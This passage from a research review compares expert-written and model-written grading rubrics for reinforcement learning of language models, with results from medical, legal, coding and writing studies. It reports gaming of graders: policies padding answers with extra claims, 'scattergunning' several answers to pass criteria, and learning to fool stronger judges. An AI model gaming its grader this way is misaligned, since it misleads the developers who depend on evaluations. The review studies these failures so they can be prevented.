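The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The policy apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims, much as in the Paris example.

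But the 78.4% figure may overstate the harm. When judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer, so the instructions penalised the habit that the rubrics encouraged. No doctors compared the answers. On HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and the panel preferred the original model in 57% of the cases where it had a preference.

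The stronger judge prevented most of the wrong credits but did not supply the missing penalties. Overall quality still fell, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. A stronger judge can also make exploitation harder to detect. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that trained policies against judges that reasoned before marking. The policies learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

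### Scattergunning in expert-written tasks

Experts leave similar gaps in their rubrics. Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1*, a benchmark of 240 tasks in banking, consulting and law, has 955 pass-or-fail criteria, about four per task. In the benchmark's first version, the criteria checked only whether an answer included the correct information. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early July Mercor found models raising their scores by giving several answers to tasks that had only one, which it calls "scattergunning". For example, a model unsure whether a valuation should use the mean or the median could present both and pass, even though a banker would have to choose one.

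Mercor's experts audited the tasks to make sure each had a single answer that the files supported. The company also told models not to scattergun, and replaced the judge. Researchers labelled 1,407 rubric items from 337 trajectories by hand. They used these labels to automatically improve the instructions for the new judge, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, so that it would give zero to a scattergunned item without failing the whole answer. They kept 354 of the labelled items for testing.

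On these, the new judge detected far more scattergunning and was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. But its false-negative rate rose from 5.3% to 8.0%, partly because a hedge can look like a legitimate note in parentheses. Under the new judge, some older models lost more than 20% on the benchmark despite the warning, while most newer ones lost nothing.

Changing the judge fixed the omission here because every rubric lacked the same penalty, which a single instruction could supply. A fact missing from one medical rubric would need its own criterion. The benchmark is only for evaluation, and Bennett and colleagues do not say how the models learned to scattergun. But if a developer trained a model on such rubrics, the original judge would reinforce scattergunning, and the new one might discourage useful caveats.

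### Adding criteria during training

Another approach is to update the rubric as the policy changes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), another Scale AI study, started with human-written rubrics. Before each policy update, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to each prompt, with one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from an earlier version. It listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new weighted criteria, usually about eight after removing duplicates.

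The researchers also show mathematically that if the existing criteria are sound and correctly graded, the error in the training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding missing criteria lowers this limit, but the result doesn't cover new criteria that are wrong.

In one of the paper's examples, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide rewards answers that mention limewater turning milky. The paper suggests also rewarding the statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. But sulphur dioxide turns limewater milky too, so the new criterion would reward a false statement.

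The method still produced a better model than training on the human-written rubrics alone. The better of its two variants raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Much of that gain may come from longer answers, because after a correction for length the win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%. On Arena-Hard, a similar test, the win rate rose from 52.4% to 56.5%. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four more correct answers out of 198.

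### Making the judge harder to fool

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study of questions about images, addresses how the judge applies the criteria. When a criterion has an exact answer, such as a number or a time, a model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value by mistake. The same model judges the other criteria without seeing the image, because it might otherwise work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never states it. An answer that fails an essential criterion earns no reward, however many minor criteria it meets.

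The researchers trained this model with reinforcement learning, using combined grades from several frontier models. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose from 71.7% to 95.0%, although ordinary training on worked examples had already reached 94.3%.

In tests on deliberately bad answers, the system wrongly passed 11.5% of criteria on answers that never gave a final choice and 18.0% on answers designed to fool it. Without the program that checks exact values, these rates rose to 15.1% and 21.2%, but accuracy on ordinary answers was slightly higher, at 95.3%. A developer who tested only ordinary answers would therefore have chosen the version without the program, which was easier to exploit.

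With the full method, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B averaged 77.7% to 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data. Training that checked only the final answer gave 76.4% to 77.4%, and the model scored 73.5% before this training. The full method also rewarded intermediate steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the better judge. Frontier models wrote the rubrics before training, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics can still leave out evidence or reasoning that a good answer needs.

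## Ways to make model-written criteria more accurate without experts

A rubric writer that is no more capable than the model in training could still write accurate criteria if it knows more, for example because it has read a worked solution. It could also test its criteria on sample answers and discard the ones that mislead. Researchers have had some success with both approaches, and their results are the strongest evidence against Foody's objection, which assumes that the writer must be more capable than the model. Every method still needs something besides the model's own opinion to show which criteria are right, and this may not exist for work beyond the model's ability.

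### Marking with the answer key

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that language models catch mistakes they would otherwise miss when they check work against a reference solution. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B solves a hard problem, another copy of the model checks the solution and describes any flaw, and the first copy revises its work, for up to 20 rounds. Without a reference solution, the checker gives higher and higher scores while accuracy barely changes. When the checker can see one, it only has to compare two solutions instead of solving the problem itself, and it can often find the flaw.

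Wu and Raghunathan used this difference to train a better checker. The teacher was Qwen3-8B with the reference solution in its prompt, and the student was the same model without it. Training moved the student's feedback towards the teacher's and rewarded the student for accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones. The student then checked solutions to new problems without a reference. The table shows the percentage of science problems solved among those that Qwen3-8B originally solved in none of 32 tries, and among those it solved in under a fifth of the tries.

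| Set-up | Never solved before | Rarely solved before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checker | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained checker | 2.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained checker | 21.0 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, no checker | 8.0 | 23.6 |

The gains in mathematics were smaller. On the rarely solved problems, accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with the untrained one. Rewarding the checker only for correct verdicts helped little, so most of the benefit seems to have come from learning to describe the flaw.

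This result weakens Foody's argument because Qwen3-8B learned, without help from a stronger model, to find faults in solutions to problems it could not solve. However, it needed reference solutions to learn from, the problems have definite answers, and the checker wrote feedback instead of criteria.

### Criteria from published research

Most professional work has no answer key, but there may be a record of how someone did it. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025), a study led from Meta, used scientific papers as these records. Llama-4-Maverick read each paper and wrote the research goal, 15 features a good plan for reaching it must have, and a reference plan. Claude Sonnet 4 cut the list of features to ten criteria. The policy, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was given only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the same model then graded the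 plan using the rubric and the reference plan.

One goal was to automatically improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools. About half of the criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as running without human help. Others come from the paper's solution, including one that requires the method to decide when to stop editing by comparing successive versions. A model that saw only the goal might not have included a stopping rule. But a good plan with a different stopping rule would fail this criterion, so basing criteria on a paper can also make a rubric too rigid.

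In a 225-hour study, 25 machine-learning experts assessed plans and rubrics for 100 goals. They rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan, though this figure doesn't account for criteria missing from the rubrics. They preferred the trained policy's plan to the original model's 70% of the time. The 2026 conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that they preferred the trained policy's plan to Grok-4-Thinking's for 59.6% of goals. However, the trained policy's plans were often needlessly complex, and the experts judged them more feasible than the original model's only 36% of the time.

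The rubric writer did not have to be good at the task. When Claude graded Llama-4-Maverick's reference plans, they met only 24% of the criteria, although Llama had read the papers. A small policy, Qwen3-4B, went from 12% to 30% after training on the rubrics, but only to 21% when the grader used general guidelines alone. (Claude scored the plans on rubrics of the same kind, which favours the policy that trained on them.)

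The grader was a weaker point. After about 120 steps, the marks given by the frozen copy kept rising, but Claude's no longer kept pace, and the plans began to include unnecessary details. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. They noticed the problem by comparing the grader with a stronger model. They note that a developer training a frontier model would have no stronger model to compare with and would need human experts instead.

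Here the criteria are based on work that researchers have already done. They can cover problems well beyond the policy's ability, but only those that people have already solved and written up. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used a similar source, deriving rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents that only the judge could consult. A law firm's old memos might also work, if its clients agreed. All of these sources still depend on experts' work, but the developer doesn't have to pay experts to write rubrics.

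### Reading the code first

A rubric writer can also look up facts about the task. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, from Scale AI, tested this on 500 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each bug report and explored the project's files, then wrote about 20 weighted criteria covering where the edits should go, what the fix should do, whether it would run, and whether it involved cheating, such as by weakening tests. GPT-5 then graded 16 proposed fixes for each bug, all written by Qwen3-32B, without running any code.

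The rubric scores had a ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the project's real tests, which means a randomly chosen fix that passed would outscore a randomly chosen one that failed about 89% of the time. However, this figure combines fixes for different bugs, and easy bugs may have both higher rubric scores and more passing fixes. For GRPO, it matters more whether the rubric can rank fixes for the same bug. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 16 fixes for each bug solved 40.6% of the bugs, compared with 22.6% for a random choice and 51.4% for a perfect one.

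When Sonnet wrote its rubrics without seeing the code, the share of bugs solved fell by 4.0 points, to slightly below the 37.1% solved when GPT-5 judged each fix with no rubric. For fixes by Qwen3-Coder-30B, a better coding model, the share fell by 1.4 points. *Agentic Rubrics*, a blog post about the study (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), gives an example. After exploring the code, the model can name the file to change, the interface to preserve and the special case to handle. Without the code, it writes that the fix should "touch the right code path", which leaves the judge to work out which path is right.

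A criterion that names a file may wrongly fail a good fix made elsewhere. The developers' own fixes earned only 82% of the available weight on average, losing marks mainly for where they made their edits. When GPT-5 reviewed fixes that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, it classed 46% of the rubric-based objections as unhelpful, often because the criterion was too specific or redundant. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest a light human review to catch such criteria.

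In a test close to Foody's homework comparison, Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote the rubrics for its own fixes, and choosing the highest-scoring fix solved about 45% of the bugs. Choosing with Sonnet's rubrics solved 54.2%, choosing at random solved 39.6%, and always choosing the best fix would have solved 65.6%. The model's own rubrics therefore gave about a fifth of the possible improvement over chance, while Sonnet's gave more than half. The rubric writer can read the code however hard the bug is, but it still has to work out what a correct fix would do. The researchers did not train a policy on these rubrics.

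### Criteria that favour expert writing

Expert examples of writing are easy to find. Meta's September 2026 post *Towards RL for Superhuman Text* describes a way to use them. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), the researchers removed a section from a published computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. AI judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 wrote rubrics for the task, the replacement outscored the original every time. The rubrics tended to reward breadth and fluency and to penalise deliberate omissions.

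Meta's method assumes that the expert's section is better than the model's. The instructions for writing rubrics are revised repeatedly until the resulting rubrics score the expert's section higher. The next step is to train a writing model on those rubrics and look for remaining weaknesses in its text. In a small test on five papers not used for the revisions, the experts' average score rose from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 above it.

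The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B. In blind comparisons on sections of their own papers, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2, and readers of its stories preferred it 19 times to 1. These 38 judgments compared the model with its untrained version, so they don't show whether it writes as well as the experts. On Wikipedia articles, its rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10 and GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

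*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a longer Meta paper from October, includes the method among its ways to make research agents work better with people. The method relies on experts writing better than the model. It can help a model approach the experts' level, but if the model surpassed them, it would teach the model to write worse.

### Rubricon, step by step

Sometimes a developer has no reference material, only a model that can write and compare answers. Rubricon, the method that Tkachenko and colleagues developed at Handshake AI, collects answers to each task from a strong model and a weak one before it writes a rubric. In their experiments, GPT-5.1 supplied five answers and Llama-3.1-8B supplied three. A judge marks every answer three times on each criterion, and Rubricon computes the criterion's "edge":

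edge = share of the strong model's answers that pass − share of the weak model's answers that pass

A criterion's edge is the share of the strong model's answers that meet it minus the share of the weak model's answers that do. This equals the criterion's Youden's index if the strong model's answers are all good and the weak model's are all bad. Suppose that all five GPT-5.1 answers recommend about 150 mEq of bicarbonate and one of the three Llama answers does. A criterion that asks for this dose then has an edge of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. A criterion that asks for the full 780 mEq would probably have a negative edge.

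Rubricon first writes five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and any others needed to cover every requirement in the prompt. It also writes deliberately bad answers, has a reviewer list their faults, and adds criteria for any faults the rubric misses. Next, it writes an answer meant to satisfy the whole rubric, has a reviewer look for what is still missing, and adds criteria for that. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

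The table shows how closely the rubrics agreed with expert-written ones after each step, as an average rank correlation over four benchmarks.

| Step | Agreement | Number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Draft with the highest edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Add criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Check the prompt's requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Look for faults in bad answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
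| Look for gaps in a good answer | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Remove misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

A second round of adding and removing criteria raised agreement to the 0.43 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.39 for the best competing method, RRD. Examining bad and good answers for problems helped much more than choosing the draft with the highest edge, which made almost no difference. On HealthBench, Rubricon also received an expert-written answer to each task, so the model had expert help with those rubrics.

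Tkachenko and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with RRD's. They scored both policies on 500 other prompts using physicians' rubrics. The Rubricon policy scored 0.0315 (95% interval 0.021 to 0.043), or 4.5%, higher than the RRD policy, and 20.5% higher than the model before training. They did not train a policy on the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment can't show how much training on model-written rubrics instead lowered the score.

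Handshake recommends that experts always review the generated rubrics. It says this would still save an enormous amount of time, but gives no measurement of the time saved. Handshake has a commercial reason to recommend expert review, but less reason to publish a method that reduces the need for experts.

Rubricon bases its rubrics on the difference between a strong and a weak model, but a frontier developer may have nothing stronger than the model it is training. It could still use its best model as the strong one, but the rubrics would then reflect what that model already does better than weaker ones. Tkachenko and colleagues partly tested this limit by using GPT-5.1's rubrics to rank answers from newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agreement figures above come from that test, so the rubrics kept some value for stronger models but were far from matching the experts.

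### Testing a criterion by the answers it produces

It may be hard to see that a plausible criterion is harmful until someone writes an answer that follows it. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a harmful but plausible criterion to existing rubrics. Other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either by reading both versions or by comparing answers that followed them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

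| Comparing model | What it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubrics | 72 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Answers | 84 | 91 | 73 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubrics | 36 | 15 | 34 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Answers | 77 | 76 | 65 |

One method tests each proposed criterion on pairs of answers. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it doesn't, and a judge compares the two. This can make an unnecessary criterion look useful, because the edit may remove something valuable. For example, one criterion for the question "Which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime?" requires checking the options in two separate steps. Removing both steps leaves an answer with no explanation, so the judge prefers the original.

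To avoid this, the model also produces the best answer it can write that breaks the criterion, then edits that answer to follow it. A good one-step answer can point out that only 29 is not divisible by 3, and splitting the explanation into two steps doesn't improve it. The method keeps a criterion only if following it improves the answer in both comparisons.

*Rubric Armor*, the source of the Paris example, searches for omissions instead. Yang and colleagues use a model to write an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault. If a separate judge confirms the fault, another model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

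With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in all of these roles, the rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. The figure was 70.1% when the same model wrote the rubrics directly, and 74.0% for the best other method. It was only 71.7% when the model looked for loopholes without writing the bad answers, so the concrete examples seem to matter. In training, the method gave the best results in 13 of 15 tests.

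Both methods rely on the model's ability to tell a better answer from a worse one. They work when spotting a fault is easier than thinking of the criterion that would prevent it. A model that locates Paris correctly can repair that rubric, but one that treats carbon dioxide as the only gas that turns limewater milky would approve the false criterion described earlier. The judge can also share the rubric writer's preferences, as when DeepSeek-v3.2 preferred answers that should have been refusals.

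### A judge that can ignore the rubric

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a judge to recognise and ignore misleading rubrics. They started with 5,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was known. A model wrote 16 rubrics for each pair, and they measured how each rubric changed the model's confidence in the preferred answer. A rubric counted as helpful if it led the model to the right choice or made it more confident in that choice, and as misleading if it did the opposite. They used these examples to train a rubric writer and a judge that classifies each rubric before deciding whether to use it.

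They then tested Qwen3-8B on 300 pairs, each with one rubric that GPT-5 rated good and one it rated bad. As the share of bad rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, an ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while the new judge's fell only from 76% to 70%. Judgments can therefore stay fairly accurate even when half the rubrics are bad. But the new judge accepts or rejects each rubric as a whole, so it can't remove one bad criterion from an otherwise good rubric. A weaker model, Tulu3-8B, also seemed to reject some useful rubrics.

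The anchor is a set of known preferences. In this experiment they came from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback, but people could provide them instead. A lawyer can probably choose the better of two memos faster than they can write a rubric, so this approach would still need an expert but would reduce their work.

### When the policy writes its own criteria

In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a policy writes criteria for its own reasoning on mathematics problems, such as avoiding tangents after a certain step. A separate model marks several attempts at each problem against these criteria. A criterion counts only if some attempts pass it and others fail, and if passing it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right final answer. The policy also earns a reward for writing criteria that meet these conditions.

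Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and four are correct. If three correct attempts and one wrong one meet a criterion, the correlation between meeting it and being correct is 0.5, and the criterion counts. If two correct and two wrong attempts meet it, the correlation is 0 and the criterion is ignored. With so few attempts, a useless criterion met by four random attempts would still count about 24% of the time. But the policy writes new criteria as training continues, so some of these errors should average out.

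Sheng and colleagues report that this method generally beat training on final answers alone. Their result shows that a policy can write useful criteria for itself, but only when there are known correct answers to filter them. Foody had already made an exception for mathematics because its problems have such answers. The same filtering isn't possible for a legal memo, which has no final answer to compare the criteria with.

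### Separating answers on the wrong quality

Several of these methods keep criteria that separate good answers from bad ones, but they identify the good answers indirectly, for example by which model wrote them. A criterion can then be kept because it detects something else those answers share. Suppose 80% of GPT-5.1's medical answers use headings, compared with 20% of Llama's. A criterion that requires headings then has an edge of 0.6. If GPT-5.1 gives the right bicarbonate dose 90% of the time and Llama 50%, the criterion for the dose has an edge of only 0.4.

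During training, all the answers come from one policy. If its good and bad answers use headings equally often, the headings criterion has a Youden's index of 0 and gives no useful guidance, despite its high edge between models. Rubricon would probably remove this criterion, because a weak answer could easily include headings. It might keep a long list of required details, which strong models are more likely to cover because their answers are longer. Similarly, Meta's search for criteria that favour expert writing could find harmless habits of human authors instead of the qualities that make their writing better.

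A lack of separation is also hard to interpret. If every sample answer fails a criterion, its edge is 0, so Rubricon's limit of −0.10 doesn't remove it. The criterion may describe something important that no current model does, which is what a frontier developer most wants to find. Or it may be false or impossible to meet, like the demand for 916 ng/dL in the testosterone rubric.

Li and colleagues had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 create whole benchmarks, including the grading criteria. The agent was meant to write tasks that other models would fail, but a low score could also mean that a task was broken or impossible, so they had a model review the tasks for such faults. When the agent chose its own subject and worked without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark. Opus 5 scored 65.9 on a benchmark about peer review for which people had given the agent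 detailed instructions and source material. This only suggests that human guidance helped, because the subjects differed and the unaided result came from a single run.

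## Models trained on expert-written and model-written rubrics compared

A model-written rubric can differ a lot from an expert's and still train a good model, because the update depends only on how the rubric ranks the policy's own answers. The direct test is to train the same policy on each and compare the results.

### The first comparison, on medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues ran what appears to be the first such test in July 2025, as a side experiment in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They chose HealthBench because doctors had already written criteria for its conversations. They set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 others. One run used the doctors' criteria, one used criteria that a model wrote with access to a reference answer, and one used criteria that a model wrote without it. In all three, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall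 rating. The table also includes two runs without rubrics.

| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |

Rubrics that the model wrote with access to a reference answer trained the policy as well as the doctors' rubrics did. The model's rubrics led by 1.1 points, but this means little because what looks like the same set-up scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. If anything, the test favoured the doctors' rubrics, because the final scores were also based on doctors' criteria.

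The reference answers came from experts, however, so this result shows only that an expert's answer can replace an expert's rubric. When the model wrote rubrics without a reference answer, the policy scored 2.8 points lower than with the doctors' rubrics, but 8.1 points higher than with the judge's rating alone.

Gunjal and colleagues also varied the model that wrote the rubrics, again without reference answers. Training with GPT-4o's rubrics gave a score of 34.2%, close to the score with the doctors' rubrics. Rubrics from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a model very similar to the policy, gave 31.9%. Compared with training on the judge's rating alone, Qwen's rubrics produced nearly three quarters of the gain that the doctors' rubrics did. Few training runs come closer to the situation in Foody's homework comparison, and the result was far from "unworkable".

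Two features of the experiment may have reduced the effect of bad criteria. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was more capable than the policy. It also gave one overall rating, so it could ignore a criterion that seemed wrong, whereas a weighted sum would have counted that criterion in full. The policy was a small model answering questions that larger models could already answer well, so the experiment provides little evidence about training frontier models.

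### Later results in medicine and science

Three months later, a second team at Scale AI found instead that models trained on human-written rubrics did better, often significantly, than those trained on model-written ones. In their study of rubrics that grow during training, Rezaei and colleagues also compared fixed human-written rubrics with rubrics from o3-mini, using the same prompts, policy and grader. The prompts were 1,500 everyday requests and 1,864 problems in science and mathematics.

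How the test was graded may explain part of this, because the test rubrics came from the same annotation process as the human-written training rubrics. But the HealthBench test had a similar bias, and the doctors' rubrics still gained no lead. The subject may matter more, since a rubric for a hard physics problem has to contain the right physics. Scale AI sells expert-written data, so the earlier tie suited its business less than this result did.

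Training on model-written rubrics alone can produce high scores. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base reached 69.3 on HealthBench after such training, compared with 67.2 for the much larger GPT-5. The model first learned to imitate answers that scored well on the rubrics and then went through reinforcement learning. The high score calls for some caution, because when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on rubrics from the same collection, a panel judging without rubrics mostly preferred the untrained model's medical answers. The RubricHub result also does not show how much doctors' rubrics would have added.

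In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 drafted rubrics for 7,034 medical questions and 111 doctors corrected them. Two doctors had to accept each rubric, and three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of revision. The doctors' work took 632 hours and cost $15,173, or about $2.16 per rubric. Training on the data raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on HealthBench Hard, a set of the benchmark's more difficult conversations, from 5.2% to 22.9%. That rise does not by itself show how much the corrections helped, because GPT-5.1's drafts might have produced a good part of it.

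### Mercor's training runs

Mercor's evidence comes from longer professional tasks. *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, January 2026) describes how Applied Compute, which trains custom agents for businesses, trained the open model GLM 4.6 on 874 of Mercor's tasks, using each task once and leaving the rubrics unchanged. Before training, the model met every criterion on its first attempt 3.8% of the time on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents. Training nearly doubled that rate overall and tripled the rate on corporate law tasks.

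In one test task, the models had to determine whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The untrained model assumed that the payments matched each shareholder's stake and wrote a professional-looking memo concluding that the company was in substantial compliance. The trained model read the relevant parts of the tax code, checked the payments with short programs and found that one shareholder had received too much in two different years.

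Foody described the second run, which trained GLM 4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks, in the Sequoia talk. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that before training, the model used code in only 19% of its attempts and often failed to open the right documents. After training, it used code in 98% of its attempts and needed 43 steps on average instead of 72.

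Its final answers also became about three times as long. Mercor considered this growth moderate and took it as a sign that the model was not simply listing everything it found. But Mercor later found models scattergunning on this version of APEX-Agents, so some of the gain could have come from that.

The results on other benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement. *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the model's score rose from 26.5% to 34.6% on Toolathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools. In a single run on GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, graders rated 62.7% of the model's work at least as good as a professional's, up from 55.0%. On APEX, another Mercor benchmark, the score rose from 52.5% to 58.2%, with the clearest gain in medicine.

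None of the training tasks were medical. Robinson attributes the medical gain to better working habits, such as keeping important details in the final answer. For example, the untrained model recommended a colonoscopy without specifying biopsies, while the trained model included them. Checking for habits like this, or for finding and opening the right file, takes less specialist knowledge than checking a point of tax law. A model might therefore write adequate criteria for these habits, so part of Mercor's gain might be possible without expert-written rubrics.

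### The open reproduction

In September, Mercor repeated the experiment with SkyRL, a public training library from Berkeley, and released the training script, the trained models and records of their test attempts. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports that training on 1,928 expert-written tasks raised the first-attempt score of Qwen3.5-397B from 16.11% to 27.29%. Most of the improvement carried over when the team replaced the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its attempts. The trained models also did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

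The same post reports a gain that required no training. The team fixed faults in the harness, such as missing software packages and a presentation tool that returned nothing even when it had worked. These fixes raised the average reward of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 22.74% to 28.69%, roughly what one pass through the training tasks would have added on the faulty harness. Some tasks were also hard to learn until the team replaced the program that extracted an agent's file changes. The old program had been giving the judge garbled work, so good rubrics were of little use on those tasks.

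Mercor concludes that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the data, because the best algorithmic change added 3.9 points and training as a whole added 10 to 12. But every run used Mercor's own data, so the comparison shows only that training on these tasks is better than not training. No run tested how well other tasks or rubrics would have worked.

### Surge AI's thousand examples

Surge AI, another seller of expert-made data, trained Qwen3-4B on prompts with many interlocking requirements. For instance, a kitchen schedule might have to keep anyone with a religious dietary restriction away from pork. Experts prepared 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each, and Surge used 900 for training. The share of criteria the model met on the other 100 prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF, a test of following instructions, and 10.1 on MultiChallenge,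 which tests long conversations.

Surge's rubric writers test each criterion against the judge before using it. The writer marks an answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same mark, then edits the answer so that the correct mark changes and checks that the judge's mark changes too. This testing may account for some of the rubrics' value, and a developer could test model-written criteria the same way if someone supplied the correct marks.

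Surge AI compares its gain on AdvancedIF with the 6.7-point gain Meta reported for a system trained on about 14,000 prompts with a largely automated reward. Surge calls the comparison only suggestive, since the models and methods differed. Surge also helped Meta build AdvancedIF, so the test is not fully independent.

The Mercor and Surge runs show that models can learn a lot from small amounts of expert-made material. But each expert-made task combines a realistic request, a rubric, and often a set of files. None of these runs replaced the rubrics while keeping the requests and files the same, so they don't show which part produced the gains.

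### Ultramarine, trained without expert-written tasks

On 14 October 2026 the company Paper Instruments announced a model trained on synthesised tasks in finance, law, consulting and operations. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for each field that produces the working environment, the request and the rubric. The company considered buying expert-written tasks but decided against it, arguing that they are expensive to produce in quantity and that narrow human-written rubrics still reject defensible answers. Qi and colleagues found rigid items in expert-written rubrics, which supports the second argument.

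The company puts most of its effort into wording criteria. In one of its examples, a memo must tell a board that it can approve a forecast now but that lawyers still have to clear the public wording. A criterion that requires the phrase "sole forecast basis" would reject two of three correct answers because they word or order the point differently. A criterion that requires a useful forecast update would accept three incomplete answers. The final version requires the memo to separate what the board can approve now from what lawyers must still clear, and it sorts all six answers correctly.

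Training the base model, GLM-5.3 Flash, on synthesised tasks and rubrics raised its scores on all six benchmarks that Paper Instruments used, by 4.1 points on average. The largest gain, 7.3 points, was on the company's own test suite, and the other five gains average 3.4. On Mercor's APEX-Agents 1.1, where experts wrote the criteria, the score rose from 52.8 to 57.0. This is evidence that such training can improve a model's work by experts' standards.

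The size of the gain is less certain. Some of the base model's scores came from public results, which may have used a different harness, and Mercor's fixes show that the harness alone can make a six-point difference. The company also has an interest in the result, opposite to Mercor's, because it sells access to Ultramarine and has no expert-written data to sell.

Ultramarine contradicts Foody only if the models that wrote its rubrics were no stronger than GLM-5.3 Flash. Much stronger models were on sale at the time. On the company's own suite, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.5, compared with 52.0 for GLM-5.3 Flash before training. If a model of that class wrote the criteria, Ultramarine falls under Foody's exception for weaker models. It would then show how much a company with an open model can gain under that exception, but not how to improve Fable.

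BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), announced in December, is the same base model, GLM-5.3 Flash, trained on expert-written tasks in a different subject. Physicists wrote the research tasks.

### The results side by side

| Who wrote the rubrics | Tasks | Base model | Gain | Who ran it | What they sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | about 3,500 | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench: 10.9 points over the judge's rating alone | Gunjal and colleagues, Scale AI | Training data, including experts' work |
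| Model with reference answer | about 3,500 | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench: 12.0 points, same comparison | As above | As above |
| Model without reference answer | about 3,500 | Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench: 8.1 points, same comparison | As above | As above |
| GPT-5.1, corrected by doctors | 7,034 | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | HealthBench Hard: 5.2% to 22.9% | Lyu and colleagues, Ant Group | Payment and health services |
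| Experts | 874 | GLM 4.6 | APEX-Agents: 3.8%, nearly doubled | Foody and colleagues, with Applied Compute | Expert-written tasks; custom training |
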